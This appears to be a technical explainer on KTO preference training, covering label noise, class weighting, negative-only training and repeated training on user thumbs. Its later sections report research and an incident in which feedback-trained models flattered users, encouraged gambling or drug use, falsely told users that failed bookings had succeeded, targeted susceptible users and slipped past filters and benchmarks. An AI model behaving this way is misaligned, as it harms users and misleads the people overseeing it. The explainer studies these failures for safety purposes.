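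KTO's loss has no stopping point, so it keeps pushing this group up as long as training continues. With the same labels, beta 0.1 and a fixed reference point, BCO's logarithmic loss would stop about 7 nats above the reference point. In theory, then, KTO copes better with random errors and worse with systematic ones. Saturation doesn't help with systematic errors because the wrong labels agree with one another. As confident falsehoods become more likely, KTO increasingly treats the 50 correct thumbs-downs as outliers and gives them less weight, along with the 100 mistakes.

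*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is unrealistic to assume that labeling errors are unrelated to content. For example, people are more likely to mislabel answers that are tiring to judge because they are long, or that are hard to follow. The paper's variant of DPO estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped, using the answers' lengths, their likelihood and the gap between their implied rewards. When this probability exceeds one half, training reverses direction on that pair. Standard KTO makes no such estimate and always trains in the direction of the label.

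Annotators may also favour a source, as in Nishimori and colleagues' example of someone who prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3's regardless of quality. Averaging error rates, as they do, wouldn't remove that bias, because all the errors fall on comparisons that GPT-4 should have lost, and swapping the answers doesn't change which comparisons those are. Giving a thumbs-up to flattery would be a similar systematic error.

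An experiment on preference pairs shows how a defence against random errors can fail. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic-HH after flipping some labels at random and others by length, so that the data favoured shorter answers. One method tested, Dr. DPO, gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, on the assumption that many are mislabelled. When at least 20% of labels were flipped by length, Dr. DPO ranked answers less accurately than plain DPO.

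*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for such failures. If an attacker flips a chosen set of labels and the model learns them, the correct comparisons that contradict those labels will have high loss. A method that discounts high-loss pairs may then discount these correct comparisons instead of the flipped ones. The same danger exists with KTO because saturation also reduces the influence of examples that contradict what the model has learned, though neither paper's finding is about KTO.

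### Experiments with flipped labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues support their claim about noise with results from ordinary datasets. In a test on 214 conversations, people preferred the KTO model's answer to the one in the dataset 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the DPO model's answer. They think KTO does so well on public preference data because that data is noisy and contradictory. They advise using DPO on paired data with few errors or contradictions, and KTO when there are many. But they didn't vary the amount of noise, so KTO's advantage could come from something else about the loss.

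A direct test would flip known shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, at random in one set of runs and based on a feature such as response length in another. Flipping preference pairs and then splitting them into single labels would be a weaker test, because each flipped pair yields one false thumbs-up and one false thumbs-down. The two kinds of error would then be equally common, which may not be true of live feedback.

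The existing experiments use pairs of answers and don't test KTO. Wang and colleagues ran one of the broadest, training models to write dialogue and summarise Reddit posts after flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the comparisons at random. The table gives the percentage of the trained models' answers that GPT-5 preferred to those of the starting model, a fine-tuned Llama with 3 billion parameters. UDPO here is the version of Wang and colleagues' own loss that keeps its largest gradient constant.

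| Loss | Dialogue, 0% | 20% | 40% | Summaries, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.4 | 89.8 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 78.2 |

When 40% of labels were flipped, DPO lost about 16 points on each task, while UDPO lost fewer than 5 on dialogue. IPO scored higher with 20% of labels flipped than with none, so differences of 3 or 4 points may be due to chance.

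UDPO is the closest thing in the table to a test of KTO's curve. Its formula includes an assumed flip rate, and as that rate approaches 50%, the loss approaches a multiple of the sigmoid loss that KTO uses. Even at 40%, the weight has nearly the same bell shape as KTO's. Wang and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows from their formula. On dialogue, they found that the version in the table worked best with a high assumed rate, whatever the actual share of flipped labels. This suggests that a curve like KTO's helps against random errors, at least when the loss compares two outputs. KTO measures each output against the reference point instead, and these experiments don't show whether that matters.

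The data in the 0% column already contains some wrong labels. Wang and colleagues put the usual share of noisy comparisons in real datasets at 20% to 40%, whereas *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a flip rate of 5% to 20% for most annotation. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites work that found more than 25% noise in Anthropic's dialogue data. Some of the flips in these experiments will therefore have corrected existing errors.

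How much wrong labels hurt DPO also depends on the task. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), randomly flipping 10% of labels lowered DPO's win rate on school mathematics problems from 58.7% to 56.2%. Flipping 20% lowered it to 47.6%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 42.1%. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that DPO and several noise-aware variants all got worse on a safety dataset as the flip rate rose to 30%, and that Dr. DPO was the most robust of the existing methods.

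Im and Li's theory helps explain the variation. They studied a family of paired losses that includes DPO, IPO and SLiC, after a limited number of training steps. If good and bad answers are easy to tell apart and there are enough examples, the model still ranks new pairs almost perfectly until the flip rate is close to 50%. If the answers are less distinct, it needs far more data. So KTO is not the only loss that tolerates random flips. At the start of training, DPO also gives right and wrong labels equal weight, so flips scale its expected gradient by the same factor of 1 − 2e. KTO's theoretical advantage appears only later, once DPO starts giving more weight to wrong labels than to right ones, and longer training also increases the risk of overoptimization.

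*SeaPO* (2025) compares KTO with DPO on noisy data, without flipping labels. Each rejected answer in the original training data was picked at random from the remaining samples, so in some pairs both answers could be correct. After training on this data, DPO's average performance fluctuated slightly and KTO's improved modestly. On pairs whose rejected answers contained inserted errors, DPO gained almost 4 points and KTO did better still. When both answers in a pair are correct, the comparison is meaningless for DPO, and splitting the pair for KTO puts a thumbs-down on a correct answer. KTO's modest improvement on the original data suggests that it can tolerate some false thumbs-downs, although the experiment doesn't establish how many there were.

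## What happens when one label is much rarer than the other?

With equal class weights, the more common label dominates training. If a log has ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, about 91% of the initial push makes outputs less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues offset this by giving the rarer label a larger class weight, and in their tests KTO still worked after they discarded 90% of the desirable outputs. But the larger weight also applies to incorrect labels, and no choice of weights helps when a log contains only thumbs-down.

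### The class-weight rule

If n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable outputs, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing class weights such that

$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}$$

With one desirable output for every ten undesirable ones and λ_U set to 1, λ_D should therefore be between 10 and 15. The fraction in the middle is the effective ratio, which compares the total upward push with the total downward push at the start of training, before any example begins to saturate.

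The range comes from experiments. On imbalanced samples from three datasets of human preferences, an effective ratio of 4:3 worked best whichever label was rarer. On UltraFeedback, 1:1 worked best. Hugging Face recommends a slightly narrower range, from 1:1 to 4:3. Ratios above 1 favour good outputs, whereas in the prospect theory behind KTO, the typical person weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect that most benchmarks reward producing good outputs more than avoiding bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest an effective ratio below 1 may work better.

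They also varied λ_D on UltraFeedback with λ_U fixed at 1. The data came from pairs, so the two labels were equally common and the effective ratio was λ_D. HumanEval tests how well a model writes code.

| λ_D | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.50 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
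| 1.33 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

Halving λ_D cut the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 30.5, far below the starting model's score. Doubling it lowered the GSM8K score by 10.5 points. Even a value of 1.33, within the recommended range, lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by 7.2 points. A value of 0.75 lowered scores by at most 2 points on any of these tests, so a developer who cares most about avoiding bad outputs may be able to shift the balance a little without much harm. These are single runs, so small differences may be noise.

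The collapse at 0.5 may happen because the upward and downward pushes no longer cancel on features that good and bad answers share, such as language, format and subject. Training would then make those features less likely too, and the probability would move to unlabelled outputs. This is a conjecture, since Ethayarajh and colleagues don't report where the probability went.

The rule doesn't carry over to every variant of KTO. *MR-Align* (2025) adapts the loss to reasoning models that answer factual questions, weighting some reasoning steps more than others. The range of weights the researchers derived from the rule implies about 2.25 desirable outputs for every undesirable one. They fixed λ_D at 1 and raised λ_U. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 34.1% before training, 36.3% with λ_U at 1.0, and 37.3% at 1.5. Accuracy fell to 31.7% at 2.0 and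 stayed near 32% at higher weights. Yet a λ_U of 2.0 gives an effective ratio of about 1.1, within the recommended range, while 1.0 gives 2.25, well outside it. The researchers describe the decline as typically milder under plain KTO, but their sweep covers only the variant. The rule is therefore better treated as a starting point for tuning.

### Discarding most of the good outputs

To test KTO on imbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama-7B on a mixture of Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP. They randomly discarded more and more of the desirable outputs and kept all the undesirable ones. After discarding 90% of the desirable outputs, they set λ_D, the weight on desirable outputs, to 13.33, which made the weighted ratio of desirable to undesirable outputs 4:3. The model still outperformed one trained with DPO on the complete data.

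DPO was a fairly weak baseline here. The researchers had found that preference training added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning for models of up to 7 billion parameters on this data mixture. KTO had also beaten DPO on Llama-7B when both used all the data and neither followed supervised fine-tuning. The result shows that KTO remains usable when good outputs are scarce, but it doesn't show that removing 90% of them had no effect.

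In a second experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO depends on having both outputs of a pair. They trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant and, in one version, kept only one output per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to those in the dataset 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points at 90% confidence, so the lead over DPO could be chance, though matching DPO with so much less data is still a good result.

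They repeated the comparison on UltraFeedback, where keeping one output per prompt halves the data:

| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO, both outputs | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one output per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |

These runs are closer to live feedback than most comparisons of KTO with DPO, because a prompt with a thumbs-down output has no thumbs-up output to gain the probability that the first one loses in training. KTO lost about 3 points on two of the tests, gained 6.5 on TydiQA, and showed no sign of collapse after one pass through the data. But if the researchers picked the outputs at random, the two labels remained about equally common, so the experiment tests the effect of removing pairs rather than making one label rare.

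Jindal and colleagues varied the label ratio using their version of KTO for models that refine a whole text in parallel. They removed some of the desirable or undesirable outputs from a dataset of about 13,500 examples and set the class weights for an effective ratio of 1:1. Removing desirable outputs lowered the win rate much more than removing undesirable ones. Since the weights kept the two classes' total influence equal, the drop must come from something that weighting can't replace, such as the variety of the good examples.

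The quality of the labelled outputs may also explain part of the difference. An automatic judge preferred the dataset's desirable outputs to the starting model's own answers 70.1% of the time, and the undesirable ones 47.3% of the time. The model could therefore learn a good deal from the desirable outputs, while the undesirable ones were only slightly worse than what it already produced. The undesirable outputs might matter more with a stronger starting model or a log full of serious mistakes.

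The reference point in this version of KTO also partly undoes the class weights, because it is the average implied reward of the labelled outputs in the batch and the common label dominates that average. Suppose a batch has ten undesirable outputs at −20 nats and one desirable output at +20. The reference point is then −16.4. At beta 0.1, each undesirable output is still close to its maximum weight, while the desirable one has saturated to about a tenth of its maximum. A class weight of 10 would only just make up for that reduction. Standard KTO doesn't have this problem in the same form, because it estimates the reference point from mismatched outputs and doesn't let it fall below zero.

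### When users choose what to label

In all these experiments, the missing labels were chosen at random, so the remaining thumbs-up were a fair sample of the good outputs, and a larger class weight could make up for their small number. In a product, users decide when to click, and their reasons may have little to do with how good an answer is.

Suppose an assistant gives 9,000 good answers and 1,000 bad ones, and users click thumbs-up on 1% of the good answers and thumbs-down on 30% of the bad ones. The log then contains 90 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down, even though 90% of the answers were good. The rule gives a λ_D between 3.3 and 5, which balances the two labels. But if people mostly click thumbs-up when an answer amuses them, the larger weight on thumbs-up makes the model more amusing, and the thousands of correct answers that nobody clicked on still have no influence.

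The experiments with discarded data can't reveal this problem, because a random tenth of the good outputs contains roughly the same mix as the full set. A more realistic test would discard good outputs based on their content, for example keeping only the most enthusiastic or the longest, and then measure quality on everything else.

### How reweighting magnifies errors

The previous section showed that random label errors cancel under equal class weights as long as most labels are right. Unequal weights change how many errors KTO can tolerate. The calculations here come from the formula for each example's weight, not from experiments.

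Take a kind of bad output on which a share e of the labels are mistaken thumbs-up. At any given implied reward, the right and wrong labels differ only in their class weights. The upward push is proportional to eλ_D and the downward push to (1 − e)λ_U, so KTO makes the bad output more likely when

$$e \;>\; \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_U + \lambda_D}$$

The threshold is 50% with equal weights and 1/14.33, or about 7%, with the 13.33-to-1 weights from the Llama experiment. The table gives the net push on the bad output as a multiple of the downward push it would get if every label were right.

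| Mistaken thumbs-up | Equal weights | λ_D at 13.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 down | 0.71 down |
| 5% | 0.90 down | 0.28 down |
| 10% | 0.80 down | 0.43 up |
| 20% | 0.60 down | 1.87 up |

Good outputs benefit from the same arithmetic. They keep rising until mistaken thumbs-down make up more than 93% of their labels.

A low threshold can also be reasonable if users rarely praise good answers. At an effective ratio of exactly 1, the threshold equals the overall share of thumbs-up in the log, which is 9% when there is one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down. KTO then makes a kind of output more likely if its share of thumbs-up is above average, even if most of its labels are thumbs-down. An effective ratio of 4:3 puts the threshold slightly below the average.

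Errors spread evenly over all outputs are less dangerous than the 7% figure suggests, because they also change the counts that the developer uses to set the weights. Suppose 5% of the labels on 100 good and 1,000 bad outputs are wrong. The log then has 145 thumbs-up, 50 of them mistaken, and 955 thumbs-down. An effective ratio of 4:3 requires a λ_D of about 8.8, which puts the threshold at 10%. Only 5% of the labels on bad outputs are thumbs-up, so these outputs still become less likely.

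Mistaken thumbs-up are dangerous when they cluster on one kind of response. If the same 50 mistaken thumbs-up all fall on a group of 200 confident falsehoods, a quarter of that group's labels are thumbs-up. KTO with equal weights would still make the falsehoods less likely, but with λ_D at 8.8 the upward push is nearly three times as strong as the downward one, so they become more likely. A developer with few thumbs-up labels can check them by hand, which seems worth the effort given this calculation.

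When thumbs-down is the rare label, the risk is that training makes good outputs less likely. With ten desirable outputs for every undesirable one, an effective ratio of 4:3 requires a λ_U of 7.5. At that weight, this happens to a good output once about 12% of its labels are mistaken thumbs-down.

Large class weights also affect drift. At beta 0.1 and λ_D 13.33, KTO still pushes up a desirable output that is 39 nats above the reference point as strongly as it pushes up an example with a class weight of 1 at the start of training. KTO therefore keeps training hard on a small set of good outputs long after the push would normally have weakened, which increases the risk that the model memorises them.

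Training also becomes more uneven. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend batches of 8 to 128 examples. If one label in eleven is a thumbs-up and batches are random, 47% of batches of 8 contain no thumbs-up examples, and those updates only push down the probability of outputs. This happens in only 5% of batches of 32, so a larger batch is a simple precaution when the labels are lopsided.

### Training on one label only

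Some logs contain only one kind of label. With thumbs-up alone, KTO closely resembles supervised fine-tuning, because both raise the log probability of the outputs in the data, though KTO weights them differently. In the runs on desirable outputs only, KTO at beta 0.1 averaged 31.1 across six benchmarks, compared with 29.7 for supervised fine-tuning, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was lower (5.5% versus 7.2%). An output's probability can't exceed one, which limits how far training can raise it. The main risk is that the model copies its examples too closely.

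Training on thumbs-down labels alone is more dangerous, because a log probability can fall without limit. Researchers have studied this problem in unlearning, which aims to make a model forget part of its training data. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by lowering the log probability of the unwanted text. It gives each example full weight no matter how unlikely that example has become. The updates also change parameters that the model needs for everything else, and there are no good examples to counteract the damage.

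Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They tested unlearning methods on TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. After training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on all the authors, they tried to make it forget between 1% and 10% of them. When the target was 1%, gradient ascent performed best at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. Models trained with gradient ascent tend to produce repeated words or gibberish.

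Their alternative, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), is DPO with the preferred output left out:

$$L_{NPO} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log \sigma(-\beta r)$$

The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2σ(βr). This factor is 1 at the start and shrinks towards zero as the output becomes less likely. KTO on thumbs-down alone behaves similarly. Its estimate of the reference point then uses only undesirable outputs, so the average is likely to be negative and KTO replaces it with zero. At beta 0.1, the formulas give these weights relative to the start of training:

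| Implied reward | Gradient ascent | NPO | KTO, reference point at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −20 nats | 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| −50 nats | 1 | 0.013 | 0.027 |

Zhang and colleagues proved that the shrinking weight greatly slows the drift, at least for logistic regression, which is much simpler than a language model. The parameters' distance from their starting values grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only to the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof assumes that the examples to be forgotten are nearly unrelated to one another, which is unlikely to be true of thumbs-down logged from one product.

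*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), a later paper on unlearning, attributes NPO's stability to its loss having a lower bound. The gradient must shrink as the loss levels off, but under NPO, as under KTO, it never reaches zero. How quickly it shrinks also depends on beta, and NPO turns into gradient ascent as beta approaches zero. At a beta of 0.01, an output whose log-probability has fallen by 20 nats keeps 90% of its initial weight under NPO and 99% under KTO, so a low beta is a poor choice for training on thumbs-down labels alone.

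On TOFU, NPO performed much better than gradient ascent, and its forgetting levelled off instead of deteriorating. But the runs were short. Forgetting 10% of the authors involves 400 questions, or about 125 steps over ten epochs at the batch size used. One pass over 100,000 thumbs-down labels would take more than 3,000 steps at the same batch size. The experiments therefore don't establish that a saturating loss keeps a model intact over a long run on negative feedback.

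The best results came from combining NPO with ordinary training on data the model was supposed to keep. When Zhang and colleagues gave this training more weight, the model's general ability improved steadily, and its forgetting also improved up to a point. They suggest that the retained data preserves fluent language and the form of an answer, leaving NPO to remove the specific facts. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only the combination achieved meaningful forgetting while largely preserving general ability.

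The comparison included a method labelled KTO, which did not meet that standard. But this method differs from the usual KTO loss because it takes the logarithm of the logistic function, and its bad outputs come only from the data to be forgotten. Unlearning also has a different aim from training on feedback. It is meant to remove knowledge from the model, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-down on an answer about tax wants a better answer.

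Hugging Face's documentation notes that some users have run KTO successfully with only one kind of label, and advises a conservative learning rate when all the labels are thumbs-down. It gives no figure for this case, but its general range starts at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The learning rate matters here because AdamW's rescaling cancels much of the slowdown from saturation. The rescaling would also cancel the effect of lowering λ_U, since with only one label the class weight multiplies every gradient equally.

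## What does repeated training on users' thumbs produce?

The experiments described so far trained a model once, on a fixed set of labelled outputs. A company with a live product can instead train repeatedly, each time deploying the model, collecting thumbs on its latest answers and training on them. Each round then gathers labels on answers that the previous round made more likely. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested such a cycle with KTO and simulated users. Within a few rounds, models that had mostly behaved well were encouraging users to gamble or take drugs, and telling them that failed bookings had gone through. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have since published evidence that real users' approval can also favour bad answers, though none of it comes from training with KTO.

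### One round of the loop

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Each round had four steps:

1. The current model talks to simulated users, each of whom starts from a different situation.
2. Another language model plays the part of the user and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers label the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and discard the rest.
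4. KTO trains the model for one pass over these examples, and the updated model starts the next round.

Ten of every 160 conversations therefore became desirable examples and ten became undesirable ones. Williams and colleagues derived the thumbs from ratings because the models playing users were very bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally. Beta was 0.1 and the class weights were close to balanced. The learning rate began at 2 × 10⁻⁵, four times what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for 8-billion-parameter models, although suitable rates also depend on the batch size and how many parameters the developer trains. It fell by a tenth after each round, so the rates would sum to at most ten times the initial rate, however many rounds were run.

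Repeated training on fresh outputs weakens saturation, the only mechanism in KTO that limits how far the model drifts. In theory, the reference point is the average implied reward of the model's own outputs, so fresh outputs fall around it, where their weight is largest, however far the model has drifted. In practice, the batch estimate of the reference point may be much too low. Fresh outputs can then still saturate, unless the developer makes the latest model the new reference model before each round. The published pseudocode doesn't specify which model served as the reference. This argument follows from the definitions, and nobody appears to have measured the effect.

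Ranking the conversations also means that training keeps favoring more enthusiastic replies. Even if every reply in a round encourages the user's worst idea, the most enthusiastic ones still get a thumbs-up and the more hesitant ones a thumbs-down. Real users might stop giving both kinds of label sooner, since a user who is happy with every answer has no reason to click thumbs-down on the mildest.

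### Four kinds of conversation

Williams and colleagues built four environments in which they expected the behaviour that won approval to differ from good behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these environments, covering 28 narrower topics. Conversations lasted one or two turns.

| Environment | Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
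|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling, theft or drugs | Support for giving in | To encourage the user |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see that | Replies that mention no error | To claim success, change the subject or discourage the booking |
| Action advice | The user is undecided about a risky step, such as trying smoking | A reply that led to the step, because the user then had a good experience | To leave out the risks |
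| Political questions | The user's opinion shows in the question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated the users, except in action advice, where it behaved too unrealistically and was replaced by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini also rated the conversations for harm, except in action advice, where the measure of harm was how often the user took the risky step.

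Harmful behaviour increased in all four environments and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considered selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model praised the plan and suggested how to avoid being noticed. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which were trained with less tuning of the settings.

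KTO cannot search for unacceptably indulgent answers. It can only reinforce what the model happens to produce, and almost all of the starting model's answers were acceptable. But some acceptable answers are slightly more indulgent than others. If those earn the best ratings, the next model's typical answer is a little more indulgent, and its most indulgent answers go further still. This shift can build up over repeated rounds of training, but not in a single pass over a fixed dataset.

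These models overoptimized by the definition that relies on an outside judge, because simulated approval rose while the quality of the advice fell. Stopping early would not have helped a developer who watched only approval. Williams and colleagues trained until the ratings stopped rising and evaluated the checkpoint with the highest rating, the one a company would probably deploy.

### When only 2% of users are susceptible

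Not everyone who tells a chatbot about an addiction wants encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful support, while the others rated it poorly and preferred honest advice. The model saw notes on each user, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

Even when gameable users made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while advising everyone else properly. The selection step may help explain why so few were enough, because it kept only the best-rated sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations as thumbs-up examples. If the researchers ranked all conversations together, as their pseudocode describes, and gameable users gave the highest ratings, that 2% could supply up to 32% of the thumbs-up examples. Something similar could happen in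 a product if the users who are easiest to please also click most often.

In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the researchers stopped telling the model that a user was gullible and used an arbitrary sign instead. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made a safety-trained model more cautious.

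In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model could tell the groups apart only from how the conversation developed. It still gave harmful responses in 75% of conversations with gameable users. Because it was uncertain who was susceptible, it also gave them in 20% of conversations with the other users, who had never rewarded such responses.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety data to every round of training. They split preference pairs from two safety datasets, Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, into thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples. The added data had little effect on harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training set.

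Anthropic-HH may be a poor remedy for flattery in particular, because agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred in that dataset, according to earlier research cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). This can't be the whole explanation, because PKU-SafeRLHF worked hardly any better. Neither dataset contains the specific situations in which the simulated users rewarded harm, so a model can fit the safety examples and the harmful ones at once.

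Filtering the conversations before training worked better. GPT-4o-mini vetoed those it classified as harmful. One version of the filter used a simple instruction, another used a long list of principles, a third used a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a fourth turned vetoed conversations into thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but none of the four versions was clearly best.

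In booking assistance, the filter changed how the model deceived users. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the destination. The filter missed many of these subtler replies, even though it had access to the tool's error message and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

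The result in therapy talk and political questions is more surprising. The filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, and those that remained were much milder than what the trained model produced. The model apparently learned a general tendency from borderline examples and took it further than any example it trained on. A developer could inspect every thumbs-up in such a dataset, find nothing seriously wrong, and still train a harmful model.

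### Tests that missed the change

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. The first sycophancy test has 1,070 quiz questions and measures whether the model's accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer. The second has 210 arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, and measures whether the model's feedback becomes kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. In the toxicity test, the model completes 400 sentences, 25 times each.

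Training on gameable feedback often left these benchmark scores unchanged, even when all users were gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the therapy model scored no differently from the starting model. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the therapy model safer, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have believed the safety data had worked.

The benchmarks seem to have missed the change because quiz questions and unfinished sentences don't resemble the conversations in which users had rewarded harm. The harmful behaviour was not confined to the exact situations in training. The models never saw the same opening situation twice, and their behaviour carried over to topics they hadn't trained on. A model trained on action advice even began to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

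A language model judge could identify the blatant cases when it read conversations like those in training. But only the developer has such conversations, so an outside tester might never come across the trigger.

The researchers also asked a therapy model, trained with 10% gameable users, to write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. They found only one case in which the reasoning led it to give safe advice instead. The model hadn't been trained on written reasoning, so the justifications were a side effect of rewarding its answers.

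### The loss or the feedback?

Williams and colleagues argue that imperfect feedback causes the manipulative behaviour and that other training methods would produce it too. They chose KTO as a stand-in for stronger methods, which they expect to make manipulation more effective.

The experiment with two kinds of user is the best evidence that the harm comes from the labels rather than from KTO. One model, trained with one loss in one run, gave harmful advice to the users who rewarded it and sound advice to those who didn't. A defect of KTO that damaged outputs regardless of their labels would have affected both groups. A model that earned a thumbs-up from every gameable user would also be a bad model however it was trained, so the fault would still lie in the labels.

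There is less evidence for the second part. The researchers first used a version of Expert Iteration, which selects the best-rated conversations in the same way but trains on them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, using no undesirable examples and no reference point. They report similar results, with slower and less reliable progress, but give no figures. So the harm doesn't seem to require KTO, though KTO may have produced it sooner.

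*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that malicious users' votes could plant false claims in a model under both KTO and DPO. The paper does compare the two losses, but its users were deliberately sabotaging the model, whereas the simulated users here only rewarded what they liked.

A proper comparison would give each method the same starting model, simulated users and number of conversations, and tune each method separately. It would include a method with an explicit KL penalty and one whose loss has a finite optimum, such as BCO, because a finite optimum might keep the model from going from indulgent to dangerous. Most importantly, it would measure harm at equal levels of user approval, over several runs. Equal harm across methods would mean that the feedback was responsible, while more harm from KTO would mean that its loss also contributed. No published study appears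 to have made this comparison.

### Do simulated users exaggerate?

The experiments' design led the simulated users to reward bad responses. In the overspending scenarios, for instance, the rating model's instructions stated that a gameable user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The booking tool failed every time, and the booking assistant's instructions stated that users would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. In the action-advice scenarios, taking the harmful step reliably led to a good experience. One might therefore object that the experiments show only that KTO can fit preferences the experimenters wrote down.

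Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to find out whether manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not how often it does. Real people may reward harmful answers because they like having their views confirmed, click before the consequences arrive, or can't see what an assistant did in the background. The 2% result matters most here, since it requires only a few users to respond this way. Williams and colleagues add that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would be expensive and, for conversations about addiction or violence, ethically doubtful. They point instead to a user study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading the people who judged their answers.

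This reply makes a convincing case that this can happen, but doesn't establish how often. The simulated feedback was also cleaner than a product's would be. Every conversation got a rating, the same kind of user always wanted the same thing, and the model was trained only for approval unless the researchers added other goals. Real feedback is sparser and more mixed, which should slow the process, but companies have far more conversations to draw on.

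### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A case with real users occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

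The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI used reinforcement learning rather than KTO, and this signal was one of several that scored the model's answers.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the thumbs signal, better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. Combined, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

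OpenAI's tests missed the problem, much as the benchmarks had in the simulation. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide whether to deploy a model tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users' signals were positive. One measure in such live comparisons is the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which can't show that training has made thumbs a worse guide to quality.

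The episode is good evidence that training on real users' approval can reward sycophancy and that approval metrics can fail to detect it. It provides no evidence about KTO's saturation or reference point. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, because OpenAI didn't publish results for the same update without it. That comparison would have helped show whether the thumbs signal did harm only once the main reward had lost influence, in which case the balance between signals would matter more than the thumbs signal itself.

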